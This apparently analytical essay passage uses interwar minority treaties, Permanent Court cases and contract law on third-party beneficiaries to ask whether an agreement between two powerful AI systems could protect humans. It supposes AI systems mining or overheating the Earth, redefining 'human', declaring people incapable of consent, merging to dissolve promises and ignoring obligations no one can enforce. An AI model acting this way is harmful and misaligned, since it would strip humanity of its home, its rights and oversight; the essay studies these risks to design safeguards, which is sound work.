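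Courts often read an ambiguous term against the side that wrote it, which can help people who had no hand in the wording. But the rule exists to protect a party who had to sign the other side's form, and here both parties to the agreement wrote the clause.

Outsiders fare worst in cases that nobody thought about. If uploads never came up in the negotiation, A and B had no intention about them for an interpreter to find. An interpreter who sticks to the method then has to ask what A and B would have agreed if they had discussed uploads. That depends on what each could have demanded, and humans have no bargaining power in either the real negotiation or the imagined one.

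Interpreting the agreement by what the parties intended can also help humans, because the alternative may be to read it literally. If B told A that it wanted the clause because it values human lives, A cannot plausibly claim that they agreed to a planet 50°C hotter. This argument depends on B having stated its reason. If B hid its concern for humans to get a better deal, the record will make it look as if neither party cared about them.

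### How the Permanent Court read the minority treaties

The Permanent Court of International Justice faced the same problem with the minority treaties. Minorities depended on how the Court interpreted promises that governments had written.

The Court judged disputes that members of the League's Council brought, and it also gave the Council advisory opinions. These opinions were not binding, but according to the United Nations study, the Council followed every one it requested on minorities. A state that had made promises generally could not start a case about them. Poland, for example, had consented to go to court only "if the other party thereto demands". Such a state also could not reliably keep a dispute away from the judges. In 1923 the Council requested an opinion despite Poland's formal opposition.

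Another case that year concerned German farmers whom Prussia had settled in what became Polish territory. They were buying their land from the state in instalments, under contracts signed before the armistice of November 1918, but had not yet received formal title. Poland took over the German state's property in 1920, decided that it included these farms, and began cancelling the contracts and evicting the farmers, who by then were Polish citizens. The Permanent Court of International Justice heard representatives of Poland and Germany, but no farmers, before issuing *Advisory Opinion No. 6* (1923). It found that Poland had violated its treaty because the Polish law, though it did not mention race, fell almost entirely on people of German origin. The judges wrote that "there must be equality in fact as well as ostensible legal equality".

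The wording mattered more in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Rights of Minorities in Upper Silesia (Minority Schools)* (1928). Poland had turned children away from German schools in its part of Upper Silesia because they did not know German, and Germany sued. The United Nations study explains that the German-Polish convention on Upper Silesia barred officials from verifying or disputing whether somebody belonged to a minority. The Court held that parents could not choose any language of instruction they liked and ought to consider what the child actually spoke. But it also held that officials could not check the parents' declarations, so a false declaration had the same effect as a true one. With both governments' agreement, the Council later had a Swiss examiner test children's German. Poland wanted to exclude those who failed, but the Court decided in 1931 that it could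 not.

The judges could reach these results without being especially generous because the convention had already barred the promisor from disputing a question of fact. A and B could include a similar rule in their agreement. If neither system may dispute a human's statement that a field belongs to him, A cannot defend itself by questioning his title. A and B would then have to accept some false claims, as Poland did.

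The Albanian case was a harder test of the Court's method. In 1921 Albania had declared that its minorities would enjoy the same treatment "in law and in fact" as other Albanians, and in particular an "equal right" to maintain and establish schools at their own expense, using their own language. In 1933 it amended its constitution, made education a state monopoly and closed every private school. Minorities petitioned the League, and in January 1935 the Council asked the Court whether Albania had kept its promise.

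Albania argued that it had kept its promise because it had closed all private schools, so the majority and the minority were equal in having no right to run them. It said that any other reading would give the minority a privilege, and that a court in doubt should choose the reading that limits a state's sovereignty least. Greece, which had ethnic ties to many of the pupils, replied that the declaration promised freedom of education, and that treating groups with different needs identically produces only apparent equality.

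In *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected Albania's argument by eight votes to three. The judges said the minority treaties were meant to let minorities live peaceably alongside the majority while keeping what made them different. They distinguished equality in law, which rules out discrimination of any kind, from equality in fact, which may require different treatment to balance different situations. A state school could largely replace a private school for an Albanian-speaking child, but not for a Greek-speaking one. The judges therefore read "equal" as setting a minimum. The minority always had the right to its schools, and would also get any wider right the majority received. Otherwise, they reasoned, Albania could abolish the right by abolishing it for everyone, and the clause would be illusory.

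Hurst, Rostworowski and Negulesco dissented in *Opinion individuelle*. They argued that a right can be equal only to somebody else's right, so an unconditional right is not an "equal" one. They wrote that judges should keep as closely as possible to the words, because the words represent "the common will of the parties". They also disagreed with the majority about the drafting history. In 1921 Greece had proposed a clause that gave minorities a right to schools and did not include the word "equal". The majority noted that Albania had not objected to this and that a report to the Council had described the declaration as meeting most of Greece's suggestions, but the dissenters pointed out that the Council had used different words.

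I think most readers of English would side with the dissenters on the meaning of "equal", but the majority has the better argument about the clause's purpose.

As the dissenters read it, the promise of schools adds almost nothing to the general promise of equality, so it is hard to see why anyone would have included it.

The minority took no part in any of this. The Court heard only Albania and Greece, and nobody gave it the petitions that had started the case. In the early 1920s Albania's representative had apparently told League officials that a ban on private schools was coming, and that the ban would comply with the declaration because it would apply to everyone. The Council did nothing for a decade. An interpreter who gave great weight to the parties' silence might have held that against the pupils, but the Court's majority gave it no weight.

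The United Nations study takes a stricter view than the Court did. It concludes that minority obligations "had to be strictly interpreted", and that nobody could claim more than a state had expressly promised. This does not fit the Albanian case if it means settling every doubt in the promisor's favour, an argument the majority found it unnecessary to consider. The two views are close, however, if it means only that a right must appear somewhere in the text. Albania's declaration did mention schools, and according to the study, a bare promise of equality would probably not have protected them. The Court likewise recognised the Greek communities' older privileges only to the extent that the declaration covered them.

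A court of this kind would probably stop A from overheating the Earth, because the clause names the Earth and would be worthless if it allowed that. Uploads would have a weaker case, since they would first have to show that they are among the humans the clause protects.

### Why the Court could read generously

None of the judges in the 1923 farmers' case came from a country with obligations to minorities. By 1935 the bench included two from countries with nationwide obligations, Michał Rostworowski of Poland and Demetre Negulesco of Romania, and both dissented. Rostworowski had represented Poland in the farmers' case. Nationality cannot fully explain the dissents, because the third dissenter was the Court's British president, Cecil Hurst, and the dissenters' argument was serious. Still, a bench made up entirely of judges from states that had made such promises might well have upheld the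 closures.

The Court also published its reasons, so one minority could benefit from another's case. In 1935 the majority quoted the 1923 sentence about equality in fact, and an argument that had helped German farmers in Poland also helped Greek pupils in Albania. If A and B settle each dispute privately, later groups of humans cannot cite earlier decisions, and A and B can interpret the same word differently whenever it suits them.

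Even a generous court can help only the people whose disputes reach it, and no government except Germany brought cases. According to the United Nations study, this was partly because many governments saw minority disputes as political and preferred quiet advice to a public condemnation that separatists could use as propaganda.

The most important difference between the minority treaties and the Earth clause may be that the powers that imposed the treaties were not bound by them, and so lost nothing from a broad reading. Under the Earth clause, A and B each make the promise as well as receive it, so any broad reading that B obtains against A also binds B. Both systems would have that in mind when they chose an interpreter.

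### Contracts between language models

AI agents already negotiate contracts with each other in experiments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models played a board game. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a sixteen-square grid and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a red or blue square uses a chip of that color, but Red has no blue chips and Blue has no red ones. A player who reaches the opposite corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The players can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but they can break those promises.

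The researchers then let the players negotiate a binding contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model acting as judge turned the deal into a short piece of code listing the squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the code, which then ran automatically. In the natural-language version, the contract was the conversation, and the judge reread it at every move to decide whether the deal covered that move. Under another code contract, players shared points at the end.

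Six models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards, with instructions to be selfish. These are the averages:

| Contract | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Code, paying for squares | 89% | 79% |
| Natural language, paying for squares | 75% | 57% |
| Code, sharing points | 78% | 62% |

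The gap was wider on the boards where each player needed the other's chips. Both players finished in 79% of games with a code contract for squares, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

Under natural-language contracts, only 3 of the 1,155 moves that the judge approved fell outside the deal, each time because it confused neighbouring squares. This does not show how often it refused a move that the deal did cover. The problem was how the players behaved. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, and on these boards the players needed four chips from each other, so they still had to trade for the rest. With a natural-language contract, they proposed fewer than half as many trades as with a code contract. When they declined a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the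 models relied too heavily on the contract they already had.

So a language model can apply a clear agreement to a simple case, and these six were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But every dispute in the game was about whether a square was on a list. A better model would mix up fewer squares, but it could not look up an answer that the parties had never agreed on. The game also had no outsiders, so it cannot show how a judge would treat one.

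Even the code contracts needed interpretation, but it happened earlier, when the judge turned a conversation into code and the players checked the result. In one negotiation, Red offered a red chip for a blue square, which would have been useless to Blue. Blue noticed the mistake because it would have hurt Blue. Red also benefited from always opening the negotiation. In the points contracts, it secured about 60% of the points even on boards that gave it no advantage. On boards where only Blue needed help, code contracts for squares raised Blue's score by 68%, but Blue was a party and could refuse to sign.

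### Whether code or an arbiter removes the problem

To put the Earth clause into code, A and B would have to replace "alone" with things a machine can measure. They might require sunlight at the top of the atmosphere to stay within 0.5% of its present strength, and forbid any large object to come closer than the Moon. These limits would settle most arguments about sunlight, but they would permit the heat from A's collectors unless A and B also limited infrared radiation. A and B could keep adding limits, but each one would depend on A or B foreseeing a danger to humans and wanting to prevent it. Wyse and colleagues also expect code to work less well where nobody can foresee every outcome.

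An arbiter that can think would need an instruction rather than a complete list, and the choice of instruction could settle both of the disputes described above in advance.

| Instruction to the arbiter | Heat from A's collectors | People who upload later |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce these measured limits | Allowed unless a limit covers it | Unprotected unless a definition includes them |
| Do what A and B meant | Depends on why they wanted the clause | Probably unprotected |
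| Keep the Earth fit for the people living there | Forbidden | Unprotected once they leave |
| Protect the interests of all humans | Forbidden | Depends on what the arbiter counts as human |

An arbiter built by A and B has advantages over the Permanent Court. It need not come from any country, and A and B can make it indifferent to which of them wins. But they also give it its purpose, whereas the judges in The Hague could adopt a purpose that Albania disliked, because Albania had not designed them. If A and B tell the arbiter to carry out their intentions, it will do so faithfully, and the more capable judge will leave humans at the same disadvantage as before. If they tell it to protect humans, it may read the clause more generously than any court has read a treaty, but A or B has to want that enough to insist on it.

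Before putting the arbiter into service, A and B could test it on a million imaginary disputes and change its instructions until they both liked the answers. If they did this before either had built any collectors, neither would know which side of a future dispute it would be on, so both would have a reason to want rules that were fair between them. But they would already know that neither would be living on the Earth, so this uncertainty would not give them a reason to want rules that were fair to humans.

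## Who could change or end the agreement

Most life insurance policies let a parent who has named her children as beneficiaries name somebody else later. When she dies, that power ends and the insurer owes the children the money. Lawyers say the children's right has then vested. The parties to a contract can agree to remove a beneficiary's right without the beneficiary's consent only until it vests. If A and B cancelled the Earth clause before humans' right had vested, even a generous court could do nothing for humans, because nobody would have broken a promise.

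A and B could easily find a reason to cancel the clause protecting humans. Suppose B asked for the clause and values it at 2 units of resources, and A later discovers it could gain 5 units by mining the Earth. If A pays B 3 units to give up the clause, A is 2 units better off and B is 1 unit better off. The value B places on the clause already includes any concern it has for humans, and their other losses don't affect the price.

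### When a right becomes permanent

American courts have disagreed about when vesting happens, and the Illinois Supreme Court's *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) compares the two main rules. Karen Olson and three co-owners sold a John Deere dealership in 1979 to a group that included Dean Etheridge, who owed them yearly instalments. In 1983 Etheridge sold half his shares to August Engelhaupt, who promised to take over half of Etheridge's debt and pay it straight into the sellers' bank account. In February 1986 Engelhaupt instead paid $83,385 to a second bank, to which Etheridge also owed money, and that bank accepted it as full settlement. The sellers sued Engelhaupt the next month.

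Two lower courts ruled for the sellers under *Bay v. Williams*, an 1884 Illinois decision. Under *Bay*, a beneficiary's right vests as soon as the parties make the contract, as if the promisor had made the promise directly to the beneficiary. Etheridge and his bank therefore could not release Engelhaupt from his promise.

The Illinois Supreme Court overruled *Bay* and adopted section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which was by then the majority rule. Under section 311, the parties can make a promise irrevocable by saying so. Otherwise they can change or cancel it until the beneficiary, before hearing of the change, does one of three things:

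1. materially changes position in justifiable reliance on the promise;
2. sues on it;
3. assents to it at the request of the promisor or the promisee.

The judges reasoned that *Bay* in effect added a term to every such contract that forbade the parties to change their minds, whether or not they wanted that term. They thought people should be free to amend their agreements as long as this does not harm an outsider who gave nothing for the benefit. They conceded that the old rule was clearer and easier to apply. They sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the sellers had met any of the three conditions.

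The two rules give very different results for the Earth clause. Under *Bay*, humans would have a permanent right from the first day, even if nobody on Earth had heard of the agreement. Under section 311, people who do not know about a promise cannot rely on it, sue on it or assent to it, so A and B could keep their freedom to cancel by keeping the clause secret. If the clause were public, scrapping missiles or no longer building underground shelters because of it would count as reliance, though feeling safer and carrying on as before probably would not.

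Humans would also have done better under the first Restatement of 1932. It gave an immediate, permanent right to anyone the promisee meant to make a gift to. Only creditors had to sue or rely on the promise first. B owes humans nothing, so the protection it obtained for them would have counted as a gift. The second Restatement dropped this special treatment, but it does protect humans if A pays B to cancel a right that has already vested. The cancellation fails and humans can claim the payment, though A's duty is then reduced by the amount they receive.

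Future generations are in a weaker position than people alive today. Most commentators accept that a contract can benefit people whom nobody can yet identify, but that those people have no vested right until somebody can identify them. An Illinois appeals court applied this principle in 1984. Some developers had promised a village $135 for each home they built, to pay for education. The money would go to one school district if the land joined that district within five years, and otherwise to a second district, which was teaching the local children in the meantime. Shortly before the five years ran out, the village and the developers extended the period to nine years and added a third district. The second district sued and lost, because nobody could have known who the beneficiary would be until the period ended.

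People alive now might secure their own rights by relying on the Earth clause, but A and B could still amend the clause to expire when the last of those people died.

### Doing without a beneficiary's consent

Section 2 of the UK's 1999 Act protects beneficiaries somewhat more. The parties cannot remove or alter an outsider's right without the outsider's consent once the outsider has told the promisor that they assent to the term. The same applies once the outsider has relied on the term, if the promisor knows this or should have foreseen it. Illinois counts assent only if one of the parties asked for it, but under the English Act humans could write to A on the day they learned of the clause, and their right would vest when A received the letter.

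But A and B could avoid this by including a sentence that reserves the power to change the agreement without anyone else's consent. They could also write terms that allow for later adjustments. The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999) explain that section 2 covers only new agreements that change the contract. If a construction contract already lets one party alter the details of the work, using that power does not vary the contract. So if the original agreement let an arbiter reset the limit on heat from solar collectors every century, the arbiter could raise the limit without humans' consent.

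The Act also lets the parties ask a court or arbitrator to dispense with a beneficiary's consent if nobody can reasonably find the beneficiary, if the beneficiary is mentally incapable of consenting, or, in some cases, if nobody can reasonably establish whether the beneficiary relied on the term. The court can impose conditions, including compensation. This rule is sensible for ordinary contracts. If an owner and a builder need to change a contract that benefits a man with severe dementia, his inability to consent would otherwise prevent the change for the rest of his life.

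But suppose the court is an AI arbiter, and A and B propose an amendment to the Earth clause that consists of ten million pages of physics no human has learned. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 asks whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. On that test alone, the arbiter could find every human incapable of deciding on the amendment.

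Two safeguards in the 2005 Act would help. A person counts as able to understand if they can follow a suitably simple explanation. Patients, for example, can consent to surgery without knowing much anatomy. An inability to understand also counts only if it comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A healthy adult who cannot follow ten million pages of physics has no such impairment, so an arbiter that applied English law faithfully could not bypass humanity merely because AI systems think better.

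"Impairment" assumes a standard of normal functioning, and A and B might use their own functioning as that standard, in which case every human would count as impaired. A clause requiring the arbiter to judge people's capacity by comparing them with other people would prevent this. Without one, A and B could sincerely believe that they were acting like the relatives of the man with dementia, and could offer humans generous compensation for a planet they could not replace.

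### How treaties treat outsiders

Treaties can also give rights to states that are not parties. Under Article 36 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a third state acquires a right if the parties intend to give it one and it assents, and its assent is presumed unless there is some sign to the contrary. Under Article 37(2), the parties can revoke or modify the right without the third state's consent unless it is established that they meant the right to be irrevocable. Article 37(2) does not mention reliance.

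The International Law Commission, the group of lawyers who drafted the convention, had first proposed the opposite. Its 1964 draft required the third state's consent unless the treaty showed that the parties had meant the right to be revocable. The commission's members could not agree on where such a right comes from. If the treaty alone creates it, the parties can presumably take it back. But if the right comes from the third state accepting the parties' offer, that acceptance forms a second agreement, which the parties cannot cancel without the third state. The commission settled on wording that avoided the question, and one member abstained, saying that "there should be some logic in the matter".

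The Permanent Court of International Justice faced this problem in 1932, in the Free Zones case. After Napoleon's defeat, the European powers made France move its customs posts back from parts of the Swiss border, so that Geneva could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. In the Treaty of Versailles, France and its allies declared that these arrangements no longer suited present conditions. Switzerland had not signed that treaty, but in 1923 France moved its customs posts to the border anyway.

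The Court ordered France, by six votes to five, to move its customs posts back. It held that the declaration at Versailles had not abolished the zones and could bind Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it. The judges said that states can give an outsider a real right, but that this intention should not be lightly presumed. France also argued that circumstances had changed because Switzerland had created a national customs system in 1849. According to a later United Nations study of the minority treaties, the Court replied that France had not proved that the powers set up the zones because Switzerland lacked such a system.

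The case is encouraging for outsiders, but Switzerland was barely an outsider. It had formally accepted the arrangement for one of the zones in 1815, and the judges treated it as a party to a contract about that zone. As a state, it could also bring its own case to The Hague. Humans could follow Switzerland's example by accepting the Earth clause publicly and early, if they knew about it and someone could accept for them.

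The minority treaties gave the minorities no vote on changes. Article 12 of the Polish treaty required a majority of the League's Council to approve any modification, and the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan promised in advance to assent to any change that the majority had duly approved. On paper, Poland's promises were therefore easier to weaken than to enforce, because a change needed only a majority, while Poland could veto a finding that it had broken them.

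The United Nations study of 1947 did not settle whether a power to modify the promises included a power to abolish them. In 1925 the Brazilian representative, Afrânio de Mello Franco, told the Council that the system's creators never meant minorities to remain permanently foreign. He thought protection should gradually prepare the way for complete national unity. A guarantor of the Earth clause could likewise regard human separateness as a temporary stage that the clause was meant to help people leave.

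| Rule | When the parties lose the power to change the promise | Whether humans who had never heard of the clause would be safe from a change |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois before 1997 | At once | Yes |
| Restatement, section 311 | On reliance, a lawsuit or requested assent, or at once if the promise says so | Only if A and B had made it irrevocable |
| British Act of 1999 | On assent or on reliance that the promisor knew of or should have foreseen, unless the contract provides otherwise | Only if the contract required their consent |
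| Vienna Convention, for states | At once, if they meant the right to be irrevocable | Only if A and B had meant that |
| Minority treaties | Never, if a majority of the Council agreed | No |

### Poland's refusal in 1934

Poland did not use the amendment procedure. For years, Poland and other states with minority obligations had complained that the system was unequal because Italy and most of Germany were exempt. Latvia and Lithuania proposed general rules in the 1920s, and in 1933 and 1934 Poland asked for a convention that would bind every member of the League. The other governments rejected these proposals, arguing that the obligations arose from special circumstances after the war.

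On 13 September 1934 the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League's Assembly that Poland would refuse, "as from to-day", to cooperate with international supervision until a general system existed. He added that this was not directed against the minorities, whom Poland's own laws would continue to protect. Poland probably acted then because the Soviet Union was about to join the League and take a permanent seat on the Council, where it could have examined Poland's treatment of Ukrainians and Belarusians while having no minority obligations itself.

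The next day Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that no country could free itself from such obligations on its own. According to *League Assembly*, a newspaper report of the debate, the representatives of Italy and of Poland's ally France supported him. Both accepted that governments could revise the treaties, but only by lawful means. Beck did not change his position, and the other governments did not force him to.

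The promise was still legally binding. Poland had not cancelled its treaty and could not have done so alone. But the minorities depended on a supervision procedure that required their government's cooperation, and the government had stopped cooperating.

At first, A and B could not complain, as Poland did, of being bound by a promise that others had not made, because each makes the same promise to the other. They could make that complaint later if a third AI system, C, grew powerful outside the agreement and mined wherever it liked. A and B would then be giving up resources to keep a promise that their new rival had never made, and they could present ending the Earth clause as a matter of equal treatment.

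### Whether the promises outlived the League

The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, and the peace treaties of 1947 did not expressly abolish the old minority rights. This left it unclear whether the earlier promises still bound anyone (Schechtman, 1951, *Decline of the International Protection of Minority Rights*). In 1948 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Secretary-General to find out, which led to the UN's *Study of the Legal Validity of the Undertakings Concerning Minorities* (1950).

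It started from the principle that an obligation continues until something ends it, so anyone who thinks it has ended must identify the cause. This principle favoured the minorities. War had only suspended the promises, and losing the League's guarantee had not ended them either, because most international obligations have no guarantor and the loss of one already harms the party owed the obligation.

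The League's disappearance was a harder problem, because Albania, the Baltic states and Iraq owed their promises to the League, not to the minorities. A promise normally ends if the body to which it is owed disappears without a successor. The United Nations study avoided that result by treating the League as the representative of an international community that still existed. The UN could take the League's place by an express decision. Until then the promises were suspended, and they would lapse if the UN did not act within a reasonable period.

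The study's treatment of Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania is more troubling. Amending a treaty normally requires every party's agreement, but France and several other original signatories took no part in the 1947 peace treaties with these countries. The study argued that the states that made the new treaties could still have ended the old protection, partly because it had never given the absent signatories any particular benefit. On this reasoning, the protection was easier to end because it benefited minorities who were not parties to it, and the study did not ask whether they consented.

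The study contains a similar argument about the Germans still living in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The victorious powers had decided at Potsdam in 1945 to transfer these populations to Germany, but some Germans were allowed to stay. According to the study, governments that were entitled to expel them could also let them stay without the old protection, since "the greater power includes the lesser". An AI system that thought it was entitled to remove humans from the Earth could use the same reasoning to deny protection to any it spared.

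The study also considered whether circumstances had changed so much that the promises lapsed. Under its strict test, they lapsed only if conditions without which the parties would never have made the treaty had disappeared, and the new situation made the treaty morally and politically impossible to apply. A state could not decide this alone and needed the other parties' consent or a ruling from a competent international body.

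The study found that Poland's case met the test. Poland had lost its eastern territories, its Germans had gone, and the German occupiers had murdered a large part of its Jewish population. A fairly large Jewish community remained, and no later agreement had replaced its rights under the 1919 treaty. But those rights ended with the rest of the system, in part because most of the people it had protected in Poland were dead or gone.

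The United Nations study concluded that, "generally speaking", the whole system had ceased to exist. This conclusion is the weakest part of the document, though Schechtman called it unequivocal. No international body had given the ruling that the study itself required, and for Greece and Yugoslavia the study had found no ordinary reason for the promises to have ended. A committee of the United Nations Commission on Human Rights thought the study needed "a great deal of examination".

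Two arrangements survived even by the study's own account. Finland was still bound by its promises to Sweden about the Swedish-speaking Åland Islands, and Greece and Turkey by their 1923 agreement on their Muslim and non-Muslim minorities. In both cases, a neighbour with a direct interest in the minority still existed, and neither its position nor that of the state that made the promise had changed much. These cases are better evidence of what makes such promises last than the study's general theory.

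### Three ways the Earth clause could end

A and B could amend the agreement. They could narrow it without openly cancelling it, by redefining "Earth" as the land surface or "human" as somebody born before a certain date. Humans could resist only if their right had vested or the agreement gave them a veto. A system that cares about humans can arrange this in advance. Suppose B wants the clause today but fears that it will be tempted to trade it away in a thousand years. Under section 311, B can ask humans to accept the promise, and once they do, B can no longer release A from it. Asking takes almost no effort and removes a choice that B would rather not have later.

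A might also grow strong enough to ignore the clause. The promise would still exist, as Poland's treaty did after 1934, and B could demand performance if it recovered its strength. Alternatively, A might press B to sign an amendment so that A still appeared to be honoring the agreement. Contract law lets a party undo a change it accepted under duress, but B would have to bring the complaint while still the weaker side. Humans with a vested right could reject the amendment themselves because A had never obtained their consent, but they would still need somebody able to act on their objection.

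Third, A and B could merge into a single successor like Consensus-1. The successor would be both promisor and promisee, and nobody can owe a duty to themselves. The 1950 study applied this idea to Danzig, which had promised Poland that it would protect the city's Polish minority. When Danzig became Polish, the promise ended because Danzig no longer existed as a party. Even if the promise had passed to Danzig's successor, Poland would have owed the duty to itself.

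This hardly mattered to Danzig's Poles, because they now lived in their own state, but it would matter a great deal to humans. The study held that a state that absorbs another does not inherit its obligations to minorities, and gave the Baltic states' entry into the Soviet Union as an example. Under that approach, the merged system would be free to mine the Earth.

If AI systems A and B merge, a promise that A owed only to B disappears, but humans with a vested right against A keep it against the merged system. Company law usually preserves such rights. When an employer takes over the insurer that covers its workers, the combined company still has to pay their claims, because the claims belong to the workers.

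A and B might build the clause into a successor's goals, so that the successor would keep it without being obliged to anyone. This could protect humans better than a promise, because the successor would keep the clause even if it had no complaint to fear. It would also be the last amendment anyone could make without the successor's agreement.

### The price of a clause that nobody can change

Making the clause permanent would guard against such changes, but it could also lock in bad terms, as the United States Constitution shows. The Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress stop the import of slaves. It also provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million, and could block an amendment that gave it fewer.

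A permanent Earth clause could harm the people it was meant to protect. If it included the fixed limits on sunlight and on large objects near the Earth, people could not have a sunshade to cool the climate, even if everyone voted for it, and A could not send a large spacecraft to push away an approaching asteroid. If the definition of "human" left out uploads, they would have no protection for as long as the agreement lasted.

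If all the mistakes in a permanent clause are there at the start, permanence looks better the longer the agreement has to last. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each century that A and B will agree to cancel an amendable clause, and a 10% chance that a permanent clause contains a disastrous mistake. The amendable clause has a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years, about the same as the chance that the permanent one has no such mistake. Over ten thousand years, its chance of surviving falls to 37%. But a rule that suits today's Earth could become a mistake later. The Sun will be about 10% brighter in a billion years, and by then a fixed limit on sunshades would be fatal.

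A and B could try to avoid the choice by allowing only changes that add protection, but an interpreter would still have to decide whether a sunshade adds or removes protection. The rule for the Senate works better because it allows any change the protected side consents to. A fifty-year delay before a change took effect would also give humans time to object or move.

The most promising design is probably a few permanent rules against killing people or driving them off the Earth, plus detailed limits that A and B can change only if humans agree. This would allow the sunshade if people wanted it, and would stop A from mining Siberia just by buying B's permission. It would require a recognised way for eight billion people to give consent, and an arbiter with no power to declare them incapable of refusing it.

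## What makes strong parties keep promises to outsiders

When Fox broke his promise to pay Lawrence, Lawrence took him to court. Lawrence did not need to be stronger than Fox, because a sheriff could have seized Fox's goods if he had ignored the judgment. Contract law can give a beneficiary a useful right because the state enforces court judgments and has more force than anyone who owes money under a contract.

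An outsider's right under an agreement loses its value when nobody stronger than the promisor is willing to enforce it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, which federal treaties protected. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 the army marched the Cherokee west, and thousands of them died.

If A and B are the strongest AI systems, nobody can seize A's machines without B's help. Even a permanent human right under the Earth clause would then protect humans only if A had some other reason to respect it. Minorities under the League were in much the same position. The League had no army, and according to the United Nations study of 1947, its Council relied entirely on persuasion and moral or political pressure. The record of the minority treaties is therefore some evidence of how well parties keep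 promises to outsiders when no court is strong enough to make them.

### How well the minority treaties worked

The United Nations study found that no state had subjected its minorities to a regime of persecution, and that "on the whole their rights were protected", despite some abuses. It attributed this mainly to politics. Czechoslovakia, which had large minorities, was a liberal democracy, and the great powers that dominated the League agreed that governments should respect minority rights. The study concluded that complaints to the Council and the Court could remedy some abuses but did less to prevent them, and that the Council was useful mainly because it reminded governments that they were being watched.

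The study conceded that the treaties had not kept the peace, though it blamed Germany's desire for revenge and conquest for that.

Historians have judged the League's minority protection more harshly. Carole Fink's *Minority Rights as an International Question* (2000) concludes that the League's cautious, political system "failed either to shield minorities or pacify their governments". Mazower's *The Strange Triumph of Human Rights, 1933–1950* (2004) reports that by 1940 most people considered the League's policies a failure, and that the coalition behind them had fallen apart.

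The study's claim that there was no persecution anywhere is hard to accept. In the autumn of 1930, after Ukrainian nationalists had set fire to estates in eastern Galicia, Polish police and cavalry went through hundreds of villages, beating people and wrecking Ukrainian cooperatives and reading rooms. The League's Council later concluded that Poland had no policy of persecution. Hungary's and Romania's measures against Jews in 1938 also count against the study's claim. The study dismissed German complaints as well, on the grounds that Germany despised Slavs and wanted its land back. That was often true, but the Permanent Court had upheld some of the complaints, including one about German farmers whom Poland was evicting.

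Minorities also objected, mostly to the procedure's secrecy and their exclusion from it. Raoul Dandurand, a Canadian senator who served on several Committees of Three, came to share their objections. He found that the accused governments supplied little information and that the petitioners were not there to add any. The European Minorities Congress, which brought minority organisations together from 1925, supported a permanent commission to watch over the treaties. British officials had already rejected that idea, which one memorandum called "a standing invitation to produce grievances". The United Nations study has a section on what minorities thought of their situation, but it quotes none of them.

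It is fairer to compare the minority treaties with what would have happened without them than to judge them by twenty-first-century human rights standards, as Cârstocea (2020) warns that both admirers and critics do. Italy is a rough comparison because it gained German speakers in South Tyrol and signed no minority treaty. From 1923 Mussolini's government made Italian the only language of instruction there, and German state schools disappeared within a few years. Poland, which had signed one, also closed many German schools, but others stayed open, and Germany could take Poland to court in The Hague over them. The treaty may not explain the whole difference, because Italy was a dictatorship for most of this period and Poland became one only gradually.

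The treaties probably did some good in the 1920s, when the promises were not very burdensome to keep and the great powers wanted them kept. They did much less good once either condition changed.

### What moved the governments

Great-power pressure was strongest before anybody signed. Steiner writes in *The Lights that Failed* that the great powers were not eager to discuss minorities' autonomy and that the new states wanted to drop the subject altogether. The victors overcame Poland's bitter protests by threatening to withhold recognition, but they could not use that threat again after recognising Poland.

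They were also reluctant to use the influence they had left. Scheu (2018), in *The Role of Kin States in the System of Interwar Protection of National Minorities*, observes that states seldom complain about how another state treats its own people, because they do not want to damage diplomatic relations. Some accounts hold that no Council member ever opened a minority case there on its own. Scheu counts three complaints by states between 1929 and 1932, all brought by Germany on behalf of Germans abroad. He cites the legal scholar Peter Hilpold's view that the complaints succeeded on their merits but did political harm.

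Kin states more often worked in the background. They helped minorities write petitions, copied the petitions and got them to Geneva, and sometimes coordinated their contents. Hungary also passed on confidential news about the proceedings, which was a considerable help to minorities because they were shut out of the committee room. In 1924 its representative at the League, Zoltán Baranyai, warned his government that petitioners must not let the League see how much they knew.

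Fink (1972), in *Defender of Minorities*, lists Germany's motives as hopes of changing the borders, ethnic arrogance and humane concern for Germans who had ended up in other countries. In a memorandum of January 1925, the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, argued that Germany should grant its own minorities every right it demanded for Germans abroad. He reasoned that foreign opinion would then be less opposed to Germany recovering land from Poland, and perhaps one day to its uniting the scattered German settlements of Europe.

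This calculation helped some Poles. About 1.2 million people in Germany had a mother tongue other than German, but outside Upper Silesia they had no minority schools. In December 1928 Prussia issued rules for Polish schools that barred officials from disputing whether a family belonged to the minority and let the schools hire teachers from abroad. Polish newspapers called the rules a farce designed to help Germans elsewhere. They may have been right about the motive, but Polish children could now attend Polish schools.

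Germany had helped German minorities abroad complain about their governments, but after 1933 the Nazi government used these minorities to undermine the states they lived in. German parties sat in Czechoslovakia's government until April 1938, and according to the United Nations study, some moderate Germans preferred freedom there to despotism in Germany. The prospect of German expansion left these moderates with little influence. Mazower recounts that east European politicians later cited the disloyalty of German groups as grounds for mass expulsion, and millions of people lost their homes.

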